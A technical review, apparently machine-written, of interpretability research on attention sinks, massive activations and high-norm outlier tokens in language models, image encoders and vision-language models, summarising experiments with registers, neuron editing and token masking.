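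The test changes only two entries of a token's vector and leaves the other 4,094 alone, a limit that matters a good deal for images. It shows that the huge values carry no information the model needs, but the other entries could still store information. At the first full stop, for example, they could hold a summary of the preceding sentence.

*House of Cards* (2024) reports that the massive activations in Mistral-7B sit on the first full stop, but move to a special start token if one is put in front of the text. A start token can't summarise a sentence that comes after it, so whatever the massive activations were doing at the full stop probably didn't require a summary either.

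### How a token can act as a bias

In a neural network, a bias is a learned constant that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input. A token can act as a bias in attention if its key and value are the same in every text.

Normalisation makes the vectors of high-norm tokens nearly identical before they enter attention, even when the tokens differ in norm and meaning. Suppose the two large activations in LLaMA2-7B are 2,622 and 1,547 for the first token, and 802 and 477 for the full stop. These entries almost entirely determine each vector's root mean square, which is about 47.6 for the first token and 14.6 for the full stop. Dividing by it turns the large entries into 55.1 and 32.5 for the first token, and 55.0 and 32.7 for the full stop (ignoring signs), while a typical entry of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.01 or less.

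*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in Llama and Qwen models. Once massive activations appear, the cosine similarity between the tokens that have them approaches 1. Keys and values are linear functions of the normalised vector, so they are also nearly constant across these tokens. We write them as *k*ₛ and *v*ₛ, where *s* is the sink.

The sink also needs a high score from almost every query, which is possible if all queries have something in common. In GPT-2 they do, according to Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. Each query there is the token's own part plus a learned constant *b*, and the product of *b* and *k*ₛ is the same for every token. Let *c* be the resulting score, treated as constant, and let *z*ᵢⱼ be the score that token *i* gives to any other token *j*. The head's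 output for token *i* is then

$$o_i = \alpha_{is}\, v_s + \sum_{j \neq s} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{is} = \frac{e^{c}}{e^{c} + \sum_{j \neq s} e^{z_{ij}}}$$

If every other token scores far below *c*, the sink's weight is close to one and the head's output is close to *v*ₛ. The head then adds nearly the same vector to every token in every text, as a bias would. If *v*ₛ is also small, the head adds almost nothing.

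For example, suppose the sink scores 4 and has a value of norm 0.1, and 100 other tokens score −4 and have values of norm 5. The sink gets about 97% of the weight, and the output has a norm of at most 0.26. If one of the other tokens instead scores 8, it gets 98% of the weight, and its contribution has a norm of 4.9. The sink therefore works as a threshold, since the head produces a noticeable output only when a token scores well above *c*.

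Real models behave much like this. Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, most attention scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while scores for the sinks were slightly positive. They also found that the sinks' contribution was nearly identical across tokens and prompts. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise. In the paper's example, the start token's value vector had the smallest norm and the apostrophe's had the largest.

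If models use these tokens as biases, giving them real biases should make the tokens unnecessary. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations. Fixing the extra key and value at zero didn't eliminate the massive activations, so it seems the key must be learnable.

A model can form an attention sink without learning the sink's value. Gu and colleagues trained small models with an extra learned key whose value was always zero. The extra key became a sink in 73% of heads, and the sink on the first token disappeared, with no loss of performance. When they instead fixed the extra value at a large constant, the sink moved back to the first token. This is among the most direct evidence that these models use sinks to put attention where it will have little effect.

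### Why sinks arise

Su and colleagues' survey groups explanations into three families: limits of softmax, circuits that produce outliers, and implicit biases. These are mostly compatible because they explain different things. The softmax accounts explain why an attention head needs a place for spare attention, the circuit accounts explain how a network creates that place, and the bias accounts describe what the place does once it exists.

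Barbero and colleagues offer another reason why it is useful for heads to do nothing by attending to the start token. As attention mixes information between tokens over many layers, the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart, and heads that do nothing slow this down. To test this, they changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It affected the other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the start token. However, removing the start token may simply break the model. When they removed it from a small model that had always trained with one, the model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

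Their account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. Across the three Llama 3.1 models, the share of heads that put at least 80% of their attention on the start token rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion. This fits the prediction, but three models from one family are limited evidence.

The accounts disagree about the effect of text length. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on sequences of 128 tokens, and more as the sequences got longer, as they expected. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained larger models and found that the maximum length hardly mattered, with sinks in 42% of heads at 256 tokens and 46% at 4,096. When they trained only on predictions at least 1,024 tokens into the text, the figure fell to 13%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words. The two sets of results might be consistent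 if sinks increase with length up to a few hundred tokens and then level off. The drop to 13% is harder to reconcile with the mixing account, under which sinks should be needed most in long texts.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel traced how the attention sink forms in the smallest GPT-2. The first layer's MLP turns the first token's position embedding into massive activations in three dimensions, and the matrices that compute keys turn these activations into a key that matches the constant *b* in the queries. In layers 4 to 11, later tokens normally gave the first position 56% of their attention. This share fell to 25% when the researchers removed *b*, and to 2% when they replaced the first position's embedding with the second position's. Erasing the first token's content left the share at 56%.

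None of these parts is essential to sinks in general. Many models have no query bias and some have no position embeddings, yet they develop sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that models learn to form sinks through whatever mechanism their architecture allows.

Massive activations are one way to make a sink, but sinks can also form without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a second normalisation step at the end of each block, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the share of heads with sinks (44.7% against 46.0%). A gate that let each head reduce its own output according to the current token cut the largest activation to 186 and the share of heads with sinks to 6.4%, with the same perplexity. Researchers disagree about why models form sinks, but in all these accounts the first token contributes little or no information about the text.

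### The same test on image encoders

Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in two image encoders, the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2. As in language models, the activations were in fixed dimensions, but the patches they appeared on varied from image to image. The large masked autoencoder had none, which fits what Darcet and colleagues saw in its norms. Sun and colleagues then changed the two largest activations in CLIP at layer 13, where they first appear. Accuracy on ImageNet fell significantly when they set these activations to zero, but hardly at all when they set them to their averages.

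Sun and colleagues also tested DINOv2 models that have four register tokens. In the largest model, only one register had massive activations, and most of the attention from [CLS] went to that register. They replaced the entire vector of every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 points in the three smaller ones. They conclude that registers are learned biases, whereas Darcet and colleagues had suggested that registers collect information about the whole image.

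The register experiment is stronger than the text experiment because it replaces whole vectors, so nothing specific to the image can remain in the registers. But it measures only how well the encoder classifies images, and [CLS] can gather the information it needs for classification from the patches. A register could still hold information about the image that classification doesn't require. The CLIP experiment has the same weakness as the text experiment because it leaves almost all of each vector unchanged. It therefore doesn't contradict the probes that found an image's class in high-norm patch tokens.

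The text evidence supports the bias reading and rules out storage for the first token. It applies only partly to image encoders, where every patch can attend to every other, so no token is cut off from the rest of the input. Normalisation may also erase less of the other activations in an image encoder. In LLaMA2-7B the massive activations dominate the rest of the vector, whereas Lappe and Giese found that DINOv2 scales them down before attention.

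It is therefore reasonable to treat massive activations in image encoders as constants too, while leaving open what the rest of the vector holds. The same applies to image tokens inside a vision-language model. *Mind the Spike* (2026) describes work finding that some of these tokens have large values in dimensions inherited from the language model. Unlike the first token of a text, image tokens already contain information about the image when they arrive from the encoder.

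## Experiments that move or remove high-norm tokens in image encoders

If an encoder stores useful information about the image in its high-norm tokens, removing that information should change the encoder's output. If the tokens only absorb unused attention, anything else that absorbs it should be able to replace them. Probes can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have retrained encoders or edited them while they run.

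### Retraining with register tokens

Darcet and colleagues added a few register tokens to the encoder's input. Each starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image. Registers take part in attention like other tokens, but the encoder discards them at the end. Darcet and colleagues suspected that the model uses spare patch tokens as working memory. If so, it should be able to use registers instead.

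Darcet et al. trained three encoders, DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, with and without registers. With registers, high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three. A single register was enough to remove the artifacts from DINOv2's attention maps. They used four in most experiments, which adds less than 2% to the computation.

In DINOv2, the high norms moved to the registers, along with the information that probes had found in the outlier tokens. A linear probe identified the type of aircraft 73.3% of the time from an outlier token in the model without registers, and 71.1% of the time from the register in a model with one. The probe's accuracy on ordinary patch tokens hardly changed (15.5% without registers and 14.5% with one), and these tokens held about as much information about their position as before.

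The effect on standard benchmarks was small. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score for labelling regions of an image rose from 46.6 to 47.9. The other two encoders barely improved, except that OpenCLIP's depth-estimation error fell from 0.702 to 0.661.

Object discovery changed much more. LOST, the algorithm that had worked poorly with DINOv2, links patches whose vectors are similar and starts from the patch with the fewest links. That patch should be part of an object, since objects usually cover less of an image than the background does. But a background outlier also resembles few other patches, so LOST probably often starts in the background. The table shows how often the box LOST predicted overlapped a real object by more than half, without and with registers.

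| Encoder | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3% / 55.4% | 40.2% / 60.0% | 26.9% / 42.0% |
| DeiT-III | 11.7% / 27.1% | 13.1% / 32.7% | 10.7% / 25.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8% / 37.1% | 44.3% / 42.0% | 31.0% / 27.9% |

OpenCLIP did slightly worse at object discovery with registers. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on its value vectors, where the outliers barely show, so registers had little to fix. That explains why registers didn't help, but not why the score fell slightly. In DINOv2, registers closed about three-quarters of the gap to the original DINO, which scores 61.9% on VOC 2007.

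### What retraining leaves unclear

A model trained with registers is a different network, so any improvement might come from something other than the missing outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues compared Meta's released DINOv2 models and found that those with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate on ImageNet at all four sizes. The small and base versions gained 0.5 and 0.4 points even though they have no outliers to remove, so the gain in at least those two must have some other cause.

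*DINOv3* (2025), on the successor to DINOv2, reports a similar comparison for a model with seven billion parameters. Four registers removed the outliers, but ImageNet accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 86.6%, and the segmentation score fell from 53.2 to 53.0. The researchers also tried adding a learned key and value to attention, the method that had eliminated massive activations in a small GPT-2. This reduced the outliers, but some high-norm patches remained. The extra key and value are the same for every image, whereas a register can change with the image. The result is therefore weak evidence that outliers do more than a constant can, since the two methods also differ in other ways.

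Registers also don't necessarily make patch tokens describe their own patches. When Shi and colleagues repeated their test with registers, the share of images in which the token most similar to [CLS] lay inside the object's box fell from 42.7% to 41.5% in a standard vision transformer and from 39.8% to 37.6% in OpenCLIP. Registers removed the high norms, but in most images the token most similar to the image summary was still in the background.

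To see whether the model needed those background patches, Shi and colleagues masked them in the input image. Masking the half of the patches whose tokens were most similar to [CLS] didn't reduce accuracy, and sometimes raised it by about a point, while masking the least similar patches reduced it sharply. The most similar tokens must therefore get much of their resemblance to [CLS] from other parts of the image. Attention seems to be responsible. When Shi and colleagues trained a small model whose attention covered only nearby patches, the most similar token was inside the box for 59.8% of images instead of 50.1%. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the model evidently benefits from mixing in information from distant patches.

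### The neurons that create outliers

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues avoided comparing different networks by editing a trained encoder's activations while it processed an image, without changing its weights. They worked mainly with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a 12-layer encoder.

The first measurement was the largest patch norm after every attention step and MLP, averaged over 1,000 images. The norm jumped after the MLP in layer 6, and [CLS] began to attend strongly to the high-norm patches right after that. This order suggests that the high norms cause the attention, not the reverse.

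An MLP has a middle layer whose entries are called neurons. Each neuron *n* has an activation *a*ₙ, which depends on the token, and a fixed output vector *w*ₙ, which training has set. The MLP's update to a token *x* is the sum of these output vectors, each multiplied by its activation (plus a constant):

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n a_n(x)\, w_n$$

A few neurons with large activations can therefore make a token's vector very long. In layer 6, Jiang and colleagues found fewer than ten neurons that were consistently very active on the strongest outlier. The three they plotted were active at all the outlier positions and almost nowhere else.

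They then wrote a search algorithm to find such neurons automatically. For each image, it marks the set *O* of positions where the norm exceeds a cutoff, which was 75 for this encoder. It averages each neuron's activation over those positions and then over all *M* images:

$$\bar{a}_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} a_n(i, p)$$

The search covers only the layers before the outliers form and returns the neurons with the highest averages. Jiang and colleagues kept the top ten and called them register neurons.

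To move an outlier, they copied each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then had a high norm and received strong attention from [CLS], while the other patches did not. They could also place several outliers at once, for example in the shape of a heart.

The same edit on randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when those neurons were given the large activations of the register neurons. The effect must therefore depend on a neuron's output vector as well as the size of its activation. The output vectors of the register neurons examined had unusually large entries in a few shared dimensions, such as 408 and 579. These entries would produce the massive activations that Sun and colleagues had seen in image encoders.

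This is strong evidence that these neurons control where outliers form in OpenCLIP. Jiang and colleagues repeated the main steps on DINOv2-L, where outliers appear after the MLP in layer 17 of 24 and fewer than 25 neurons stand out. They were able to move outliers in this model too, using the top 45 neurons.

Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, found signs of the same mechanism in SigLIP, another encoder trained on images with captions. Inside an MLP, the activations of outlier tokens from different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.26 for normal tokens, so mostly the same neurons seem to be active on outlier tokens regardless of the image.

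They also tested what triggers the outliers by changing the pixels. When they blacked out the background, outliers formed in earlier layers and grew larger. Removing the object instead made almost no difference. They think the encoder needs several layers to identify patches without useful content, and that a black background makes this easier.

Jiang and colleagues edited only MLP neurons, and they acknowledge that attention layers and position embeddings may also help create outliers. They tested few models in detail. Editing the register neurons is enough to move outliers in those models, but these neurons may not be the whole mechanism.

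### Test-time registers

Jiang and colleagues also moved the outliers out of the image and into an extra token. This token started as all zeros, and they copied the register neurons' activations to it. They call it a test-time register because it requires no training. The high norm then appeared in the extra token instead of the patch tokens.

In DINOv2-L, LOST's success rate on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of the version trained with registers. Because the weights didn't change, the gain can't come from a different training run, which makes it better evidence than retraining that outliers disrupted LOST. OpenCLIP's score barely changed, from 30.8% to 30.9%.

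Moving the high norms from patch tokens to other tokens left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 86.3% in DINOv2-L and at 71.3% in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which classifies an image by choosing the label whose text vector best matches it. Neither model's accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends on its high-norm tokens being patch tokens.

The method may not remove every outlier. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) tested it on DINOv2-L with 1,000 images and found that the median share of outlier tokens fell by 2.15 percentage points. A modified version reduced the share further, so the original method must have left some outliers.

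Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict an image's class from different tokens in DINOv2-L.

| Token | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 85.6% | 93.4% |
| Patch token at the centre | 73.3% | 88.1% |
| Outlier patch token | 84.5% | 92.8% |
| Trained register | 83.1% | 93.0% |
| Test-time register | 84.5% | 93.0% |

The test-time register matched the outlier, although it started empty and had no patch. The class information must therefore come from other tokens through attention, not from the patch where an outlier normally forms. However, any extra token can attend to the whole image, so an empty token without the copied activations might also do well on this test. The result shows that the register holds information about the image, but not that a high norm is needed to gather it.

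### What the encoder needs from these tokens

When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. So the high-norm tokens do something the encoder needs. This could be storing information or absorbing attention, since zeroing the neurons disrupts both.

In a further experiment that separates the two, Jiang and colleagues kept the register neurons at zero and added an extra key and value to each attention head. They set these to the average key and value of a test-time register over 1,000 images, so the additions were the same for every input image. Accuracy returned to 71.3%.

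This is probably the clearest causal evidence in encoders on whether high-norm tokens store information or act as attention sinks. The fixed key and value can't carry information about the current image, yet they replaced the high-norm tokens with no loss. For this task, OpenCLIP needs somewhere for attention to go, or the constant vector it gets in return, but it doesn't need image information stored in the tokens. Sun and colleagues reached the same conclusion for DINOv2 when they replaced its registers with averages.

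The method of Kim and colleagues relies on the same idea. They wanted to store an encoder's activations with fewer bits, which is hard when a few values are very large. They collected the 100 tokens with the largest activations from 50,000 images and averaged their keys and values. For each new image, they inserted copies of the result into the middle layers and deleted the image's own outlier tokens. Classification with low-precision numbers improved in all the encoders they tried. Tokens from other images are evidently good enough substitutes for an image's own outliers, although the lower rounding error could hide a small loss of information.

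Varma and colleagues got a result that seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues'. When they replaced one register with an average in the small version of DINOv2, the model's representation hardly changed, but replacing a second lowered its similarity to the original by about 0.5. The results may differ because of the average used. Sun and colleagues gave each register its own average, whereas an average over several registers might not match the constant that any one of them normally supplies. Varma and colleagues themselves think the registers have a stabilising role that doesn't depend on the image, because strong disruption activated the same five features in every image.

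If a token holds information about the image's class but the encoder doesn't need that token, the simplest explanation is that other tokens hold the same information. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding the registers to [CLS] and the average patch vector didn't improve a classifier in small and base DINOv2 models. Accuracy was 82.12% with the registers and 82.28% without them in the small model, and 84.92% and 85.07% in the base model. In the large model, adding them helped by only 0.12 points. The registers apparently contain little about the class that isn't already in the other tokens.

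All of these tests measure classification or overall similarity. A fixed key and value might work less well for tasks that need details of the scene, such as counting objects. The evidence therefore favours the explanation that the encoder needs high-norm tokens as attention sinks, but the tokens may also store information that matters for other tasks.

### What happens to the patch underneath

Researchers can also move an outlier onto a patch to test whether the patch's own content survives. Jiang and colleagues did this with typographic attacks, in which a misleading word written on an object often causes CLIP to name the word instead of the object.

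One experiment used about 1,000 photographs from the RTA-100 dataset to test typographic attacks, in which text in an image causes CLIP to misclassify it. Software located the largest area of text in each photograph, and the researchers used CLIP's register neurons to move high-norm tokens onto the patches there. The attack succeeded on 50.5% of the original images but on only 7.5% after the edit. Painting over the text with its average colour reduced the success rate to 7.6%.

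The outliers therefore removed the text's influence about as well as deleting its pixels did. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses the information at these patches and doesn't move it to other tokens. The experiment supports the earlier probing results, which recovered less local detail from high-norm tokens, and also shows a change in the output.

Layer normalisation may be part of the reason. If it shrinks the entries that encode the letters, the vector may still contain the local information, but in values too small for later layers to use.

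The experiment doesn't show that encoders routinely lose important details this way. Jiang and colleagues chose where to put the outliers and covered the whole area of text, whereas outliers normally appear on patches that resemble their neighbours. A single natural outlier on a blank wall removes much less detail, though it could still hide a small mark on the wall.

### A test in a vision-language model

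Jiang and colleagues also added a test-time register to LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a vision-language model that uses a CLIP encoder. They searched about 100,000 neurons in the encoder and selected 100. They tested the model on eight benchmarks, which include reading text, interpreting charts and answering questions about photographs. The average score was 46.2 both before and after the edit, and no benchmark score changed by more than 0.8 points.

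Before the edit, the language model received the outlier tokens along with the other patch tokens. Afterwards it received only patch tokens without high norms, and the register stayed in the encoder with whatever it had collected. If the outliers had held information that the language model needed and couldn't get elsewhere, the scores should have fallen.

This is good evidence that such information isn't essential for these benchmarks, but the language model may still use it when it is available. Ordinary patch tokens also contain information about the whole image, which could make up for the loss. The edit may also have restored useful local detail at the former outlier positions, and this small gain could have offset a small loss.

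The attention maps changed more than the scores. Jiang and colleagues averaged the language model's attention from the answer to the image tokens over all layers and heads. In the original model, the encoder's outliers appeared as bright spots in this map, and adding a test-time register removed them. In one example, with a question about the man closest to the camera, the cleaner map showed the model attending to the wrong man, a mistake the outliers had made harder to see. This is only one example, and a clean attention map can still misrepresent what the answer depends on.

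### Repairing encoders with a little training

Wang and colleagues repaired DINOv2-g without adding any tokens. They had found that the weights repeatedly stretch a token's vector in one direction, so they tried to reduce the stretching. Any weight matrix can be written as *W* = *USVᵀ*, where *U* and *V* set the directions and the singular values in *S* set how much the matrix stretches a vector along each one. Their method, SINDER, trains only *S*.

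SINDER finds high-norm tokens by how closely they match the predicted direction. It then trains the encoder to make each one resemble a weighted average of the tokens around it. Training took about six hours on one graphics processor with 30,000 unlabelled images. At each step, only the ten layers leading up to the first affected layer could change. When Wang and colleagues let all the singular values and biases change, ImageNet accuracy on one test fell to 6.64%.

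The repaired encoder's segmentation score on ADE20k rose from 48.8 to 51.1, compared with 49.0 for the version trained with registers. ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.5% to 86.3%. The encoder can therefore work almost as well with far fewer high-norm tokens after a modest adjustment. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, saw a large loss when they silenced neurons in OpenCLIP, perhaps because DINOv2 could adapt during training. SINDER also stops once about three-quarters of recent images have fewer than three affected tokens in every layer, so some outliers can remain. Wang and colleagues tested SINDER only on DINOv2.

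Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, instead added registers to existing encoders. They made two copies of an encoder, a fixed teacher and a student with 16 new registers. The teacher processed several shifted and mirrored versions of each image. Its artifacts didn't move with the image content, so they largely averaged out when the researchers realigned the outputs. The student learned to produce this average from the original image alone. Training changed only the registers, the position embeddings, the first layer, which reads the patches, and the last attention layer.

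The segmentation score on ADE20k rose from 47.8 to 48.7 for DINOv2 and from 37.7 to 39.3 for OpenCLIP. Some of this gain may be unrelated to outliers, since averaging over several views could improve the teacher's output anyway.

Chen and colleagues also found that the tokens out of keeping with their surroundings don't always have high norms. They did in DINOv2, but in OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP they generally had lower norms than the patches around them. Jiang and colleagues, however, found high-norm outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. The two groups may have looked at different tokens, since Chen and colleagues started from visible irregularities and Jiang and colleagues selected tokens by their norms. A search that relies on high norms alone, as the one for register neurons does, would miss the lower-norm tokens that Chen and colleagues describe.

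## Masking experiments in complete vision-language models

Encoders can classify images without storing anything about them in high-norm tokens. A language model may still need what those tokens hold, because it receives each patch token's whole vector and has to answer far more varied questions. To test this, researchers mask some of the image tokens, delete them, or delete all the others, and see how the answers change. Their conclusions about LLaVA-1.5 seem to contradict one another, partly because the groups didn't all study the same tokens. One group found that sinks among the image tokens contribute almost nothing, another that they hold a useful summary of the image, and a third that the language model makes little use of them.

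### Image tokens that resemble the text sink

In LLaVA-1.5's attention maps, some image patches stay bright whichever word one picks. Kang and colleagues found that, inside the language model, the tokens for these patches have massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533. The text sink has massive activations in the same two dimensions. So does LLaMA2-7B, the text model this version of LLaVA is built on, so training on images evidently left the dimensions unchanged. The dimensions differ in other language models (they are 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B, for example), but in the models Kang and colleagues checked, the image sinks had the same ones as the text sink.

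To find such tokens automatically, they compare a vector's entries in the sink dimensions with the root mean square of all its entries:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in S} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

Here *S* is the set of sink dimensions and *D* is the number of entries, 4,096 in this model. An entry of average size scores about 1. The highest possible score is √4,096 = 64, for a vector with only one non-zero entry. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if it scores at least 20, which means a single dimension accounts for at least about a tenth of its squared norm (400/4,096). They chose the cutoff from a plot of 100 questions, in which the image tokens with high attention fell into two separate groups, one with low scores and one with high.

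These are language-model sinks, because the large values first appear in layer 2 of the language model and persist to the last layer. They lie mostly on background, but only slightly more often than image tokens overall. In the Pascal VOC photographs, 90.5% of the sinks were on background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

Kang and colleagues then masked the sinks. At each layer, they set the attention scores from text tokens to sinks to minus infinity, which made the weights zero after softmax. For comparison, they masked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Masking the sinks had little effect on performance, while masking random tokens reduced it significantly. On average, the sinks also contributed much less to the text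 tokens than image tokens in general did.

The comparison has some weaknesses, two of which Kang and colleagues point out. The model was not trained with weights of exactly zero, so masking may disrupt it for reasons unrelated to lost information. They also drew new random tokens at every layer, whereas the sinks stayed much the same. The model can still read a random token at the layer after it is masked, so this control should do less damage than masking a fixed set of ordinary tokens, and the amount of damage it did is a little surprising.

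The mask also lets text tokens attend to a patch in the first layers, before it becomes a sink, and lets later image tokens attend to the sink and pass its content on. The experiment therefore shows that text tokens don't have to attend directly to a patch once it has become a sink, at least for questions about which objects are present.

### Moving the attention elsewhere

Since the sinks contributed so little, Kang and colleagues tried moving attention from them to the rest of the image. They selected heads that placed at least 20% of their attention on image tokens, most of it on tokens other than sinks. In those heads, they took 60% of the attention on all sinks, including the text sink, and divided it among the non-sink image tokens in proportion to the attention each already received.

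All six models that Kang and colleagues tested improved, usually by a point or two. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a visual reasoning benchmark, and from 78.5 to 78.6 on VQAv2. It gained more on MMVP, which uses pairs of images that CLIP can hardly tell apart, rising from 3.3 to 9.3. The researchers tuned their settings on a tenth of the questions from some of the same benchmarks, so the smallest gains may not mean much.

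Moving the attention in every head, instead of only the selected ones, made LLaVA-1.5-7B stop producing answers and score 0.0 on all three benchmarks. This shouldn't happen if attention on sinks is wasted. But the moved attention came partly from the text sink, and language models can depend heavily on the constant it supplies. The collapse is therefore probably stronger evidence about the text sink than about the image tokens.

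For the same reason, the gains don't show that image sinks had left the rest of the image with too little attention. The selected heads attended more to the image, and some of the extra attention came from text. Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly on four newer models. They removed the image sinks by editing their keys and forced the freed attention onto the rest of the image. Attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy didn't change. A lack of attention on the object evidently wasn't limiting these models' accuracy, though the two groups tested different models on different questions.

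Removing the sinks without redirecting their attention changed accuracy by at most three points in the same four models, which agrees with the masking results for LLaVA-1.5. Google's Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, so question tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have values of ordinary size and dominate the attention output of those layers, so they do contribute to the model's computation. They may still act as a bias, since a token can supply a large vector that carries little information about the image.

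### Tokens that arrive from the encoder

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, began with the image encoder instead. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most patch tokens have a norm below 60 in the encoder, and only three to five per image have a norm above 100. They found a wide gap between the two groups, and moving the cutoff that separates them anywhere between 80 and 120 hardly affected the performance of the models they trained. The high-norm tokens, or encoder sinks, received about seven times as much attention from the language model as other image tokens.

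Inside the language model, encoder sinks have large values in fixed dimensions, as language-model sinks do, but the dimensions are different. Over 300 questions, the encoder sinks' peaks near the end of LLaVA's language model were in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, whatever the image or prompt, and not in 1415 and 2533, where language-model sinks peak. The language-model sinks that Kang and colleagues masked are therefore a separate group.

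The table gives the average attention that one token of each kind received while the model was writing its answer.

| Model | Encoder sink | Language-model sink | Other image token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA 0.5B | 0.72% | 1.81% | 0.13% |
| TinyLLaVA 3B | 3.29% | 3.67% | 0.11% |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 1.17% | 0.54% | 0.34% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.13% | 1.27% | 0.15% |

An encoder sink gets between three and thirty times as much attention as an ordinary image token, depending on the model. InternVL has the smallest ratio, perhaps because it takes its image tokens from the last layer of the encoder, where the sinks stand out less. The other three models use the second-to-last layer.

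The fixed dimensions seem to come from training the language model on images. Luo and colleagues followed a three-billion-parameter model through training while its encoder stayed frozen. While only the connector was learning, no dimension stood out for long, and the largest value they recorded was 9.2. Early in the next stage, when the language model was learning too, dimension 743 reached 44.0, and it remained the largest from then on. The language model and connector had apparently learned to mark these tokens consistently. A peak that is always in the same place carries little information about a particular image, so any summary of the image is more likely to be in the token's other entries.

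### What the encoder sinks contain

Luo and colleagues used three methods to find out what the encoder sinks contain. In one, they read the tokens as words. They blocked attention to the image tokens inside the language model, so that no image token could pick up content from another, and ran each token through all the layers to the output. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the words from encoder sinks strongly matched the main object, while those from other tokens did so much less often. According to the published version, the sinks in this comparison came from an encoder head that focuses on the foreground, which may favour the main object. Still, the test shows that at least some encoder sinks already contain the name of the object when they enter the language model.

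Linear probes gave a similar result. Luo and colleagues compared the average of the encoder sinks in each image with the average of five other tokens chosen at random. For CLIP, a probe identified the correct object out of ten in 86.5% of images using the sinks and 51.2% using the other tokens. It also distinguished four levels of brightness more accurately using the sinks (65.3% against 36.1%). The sinks were only slightly better for locating the object in the correct quarter of the image (31.0% against 29.5%, with 25% expected from guessing). These results are consistent with the sinks summarising the content of a scene without its layout.

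The third method, mapping the attention that encoder sinks receive from other patches, is less convincing. Luo and colleagues found that this attention came from large parts of the foreground or background, whereas an ordinary token received attention mainly from its neighbours. They conclude that the sinks capture broad context. But a token gathers information from the tokens it attends to, not the tokens that attend to it. An empty token that absorbs unused attention would produce the same map.

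### Did earlier work mix the two kinds?

Luo and colleagues suggest that Kang and colleagues may have confused the effects of encoder sinks and language-model sinks, but this seems unlikely for the masking experiment. Kang and colleagues selected tokens by their values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and encoder sinks peak in other dimensions. Most encoder sinks should therefore have scored below 20 and not been masked. The experiment tested language-model sinks, so its result doesn't show whether encoder sinks matter.

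The criticism applies better to the redistribution experiment, which treated encoder sinks as ordinary image tokens and so gave them some of the extra attention. Each token's share depended on how much attention it already had, so an encoder sink would typically have gained about seven times as much as an ordinary token. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from the extra attention to encoder sinks. Repeating the experiment without giving them any would test this.

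### From high attention to importance

The figures above are attention weights, which don't measure how much a token contributes to the output. On their own, they don't support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that encoder sinks "have a significant impact on the model's output". If more attention meant more impact, the language-model sinks in LLaVA-1.5 would matter more than the encoder sinks, because they received slightly more attention (1.27% against 1.13%). But masking the language-model sinks made little difference.

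Encoder sinks appear as bright spots on an attention map, but most of the attention on the image goes to other tokens. If an image has four encoder sinks, they receive about 4.5% between them, while some 570 ordinary tokens at 0.15% each receive about 87%.

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of high attention with no effect on the answer in *From Senses to Decisions*. They studied how Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which processes video and sound, answers multiple-choice questions about people speaking. Attention from the last token to the video faded through the layers, then rose sharply at layer 31 and stayed high to the end. A few tokens, generally the first in a video frame, caused the rise. These tokens had massive activations in the same dimensions as a sink in the text.

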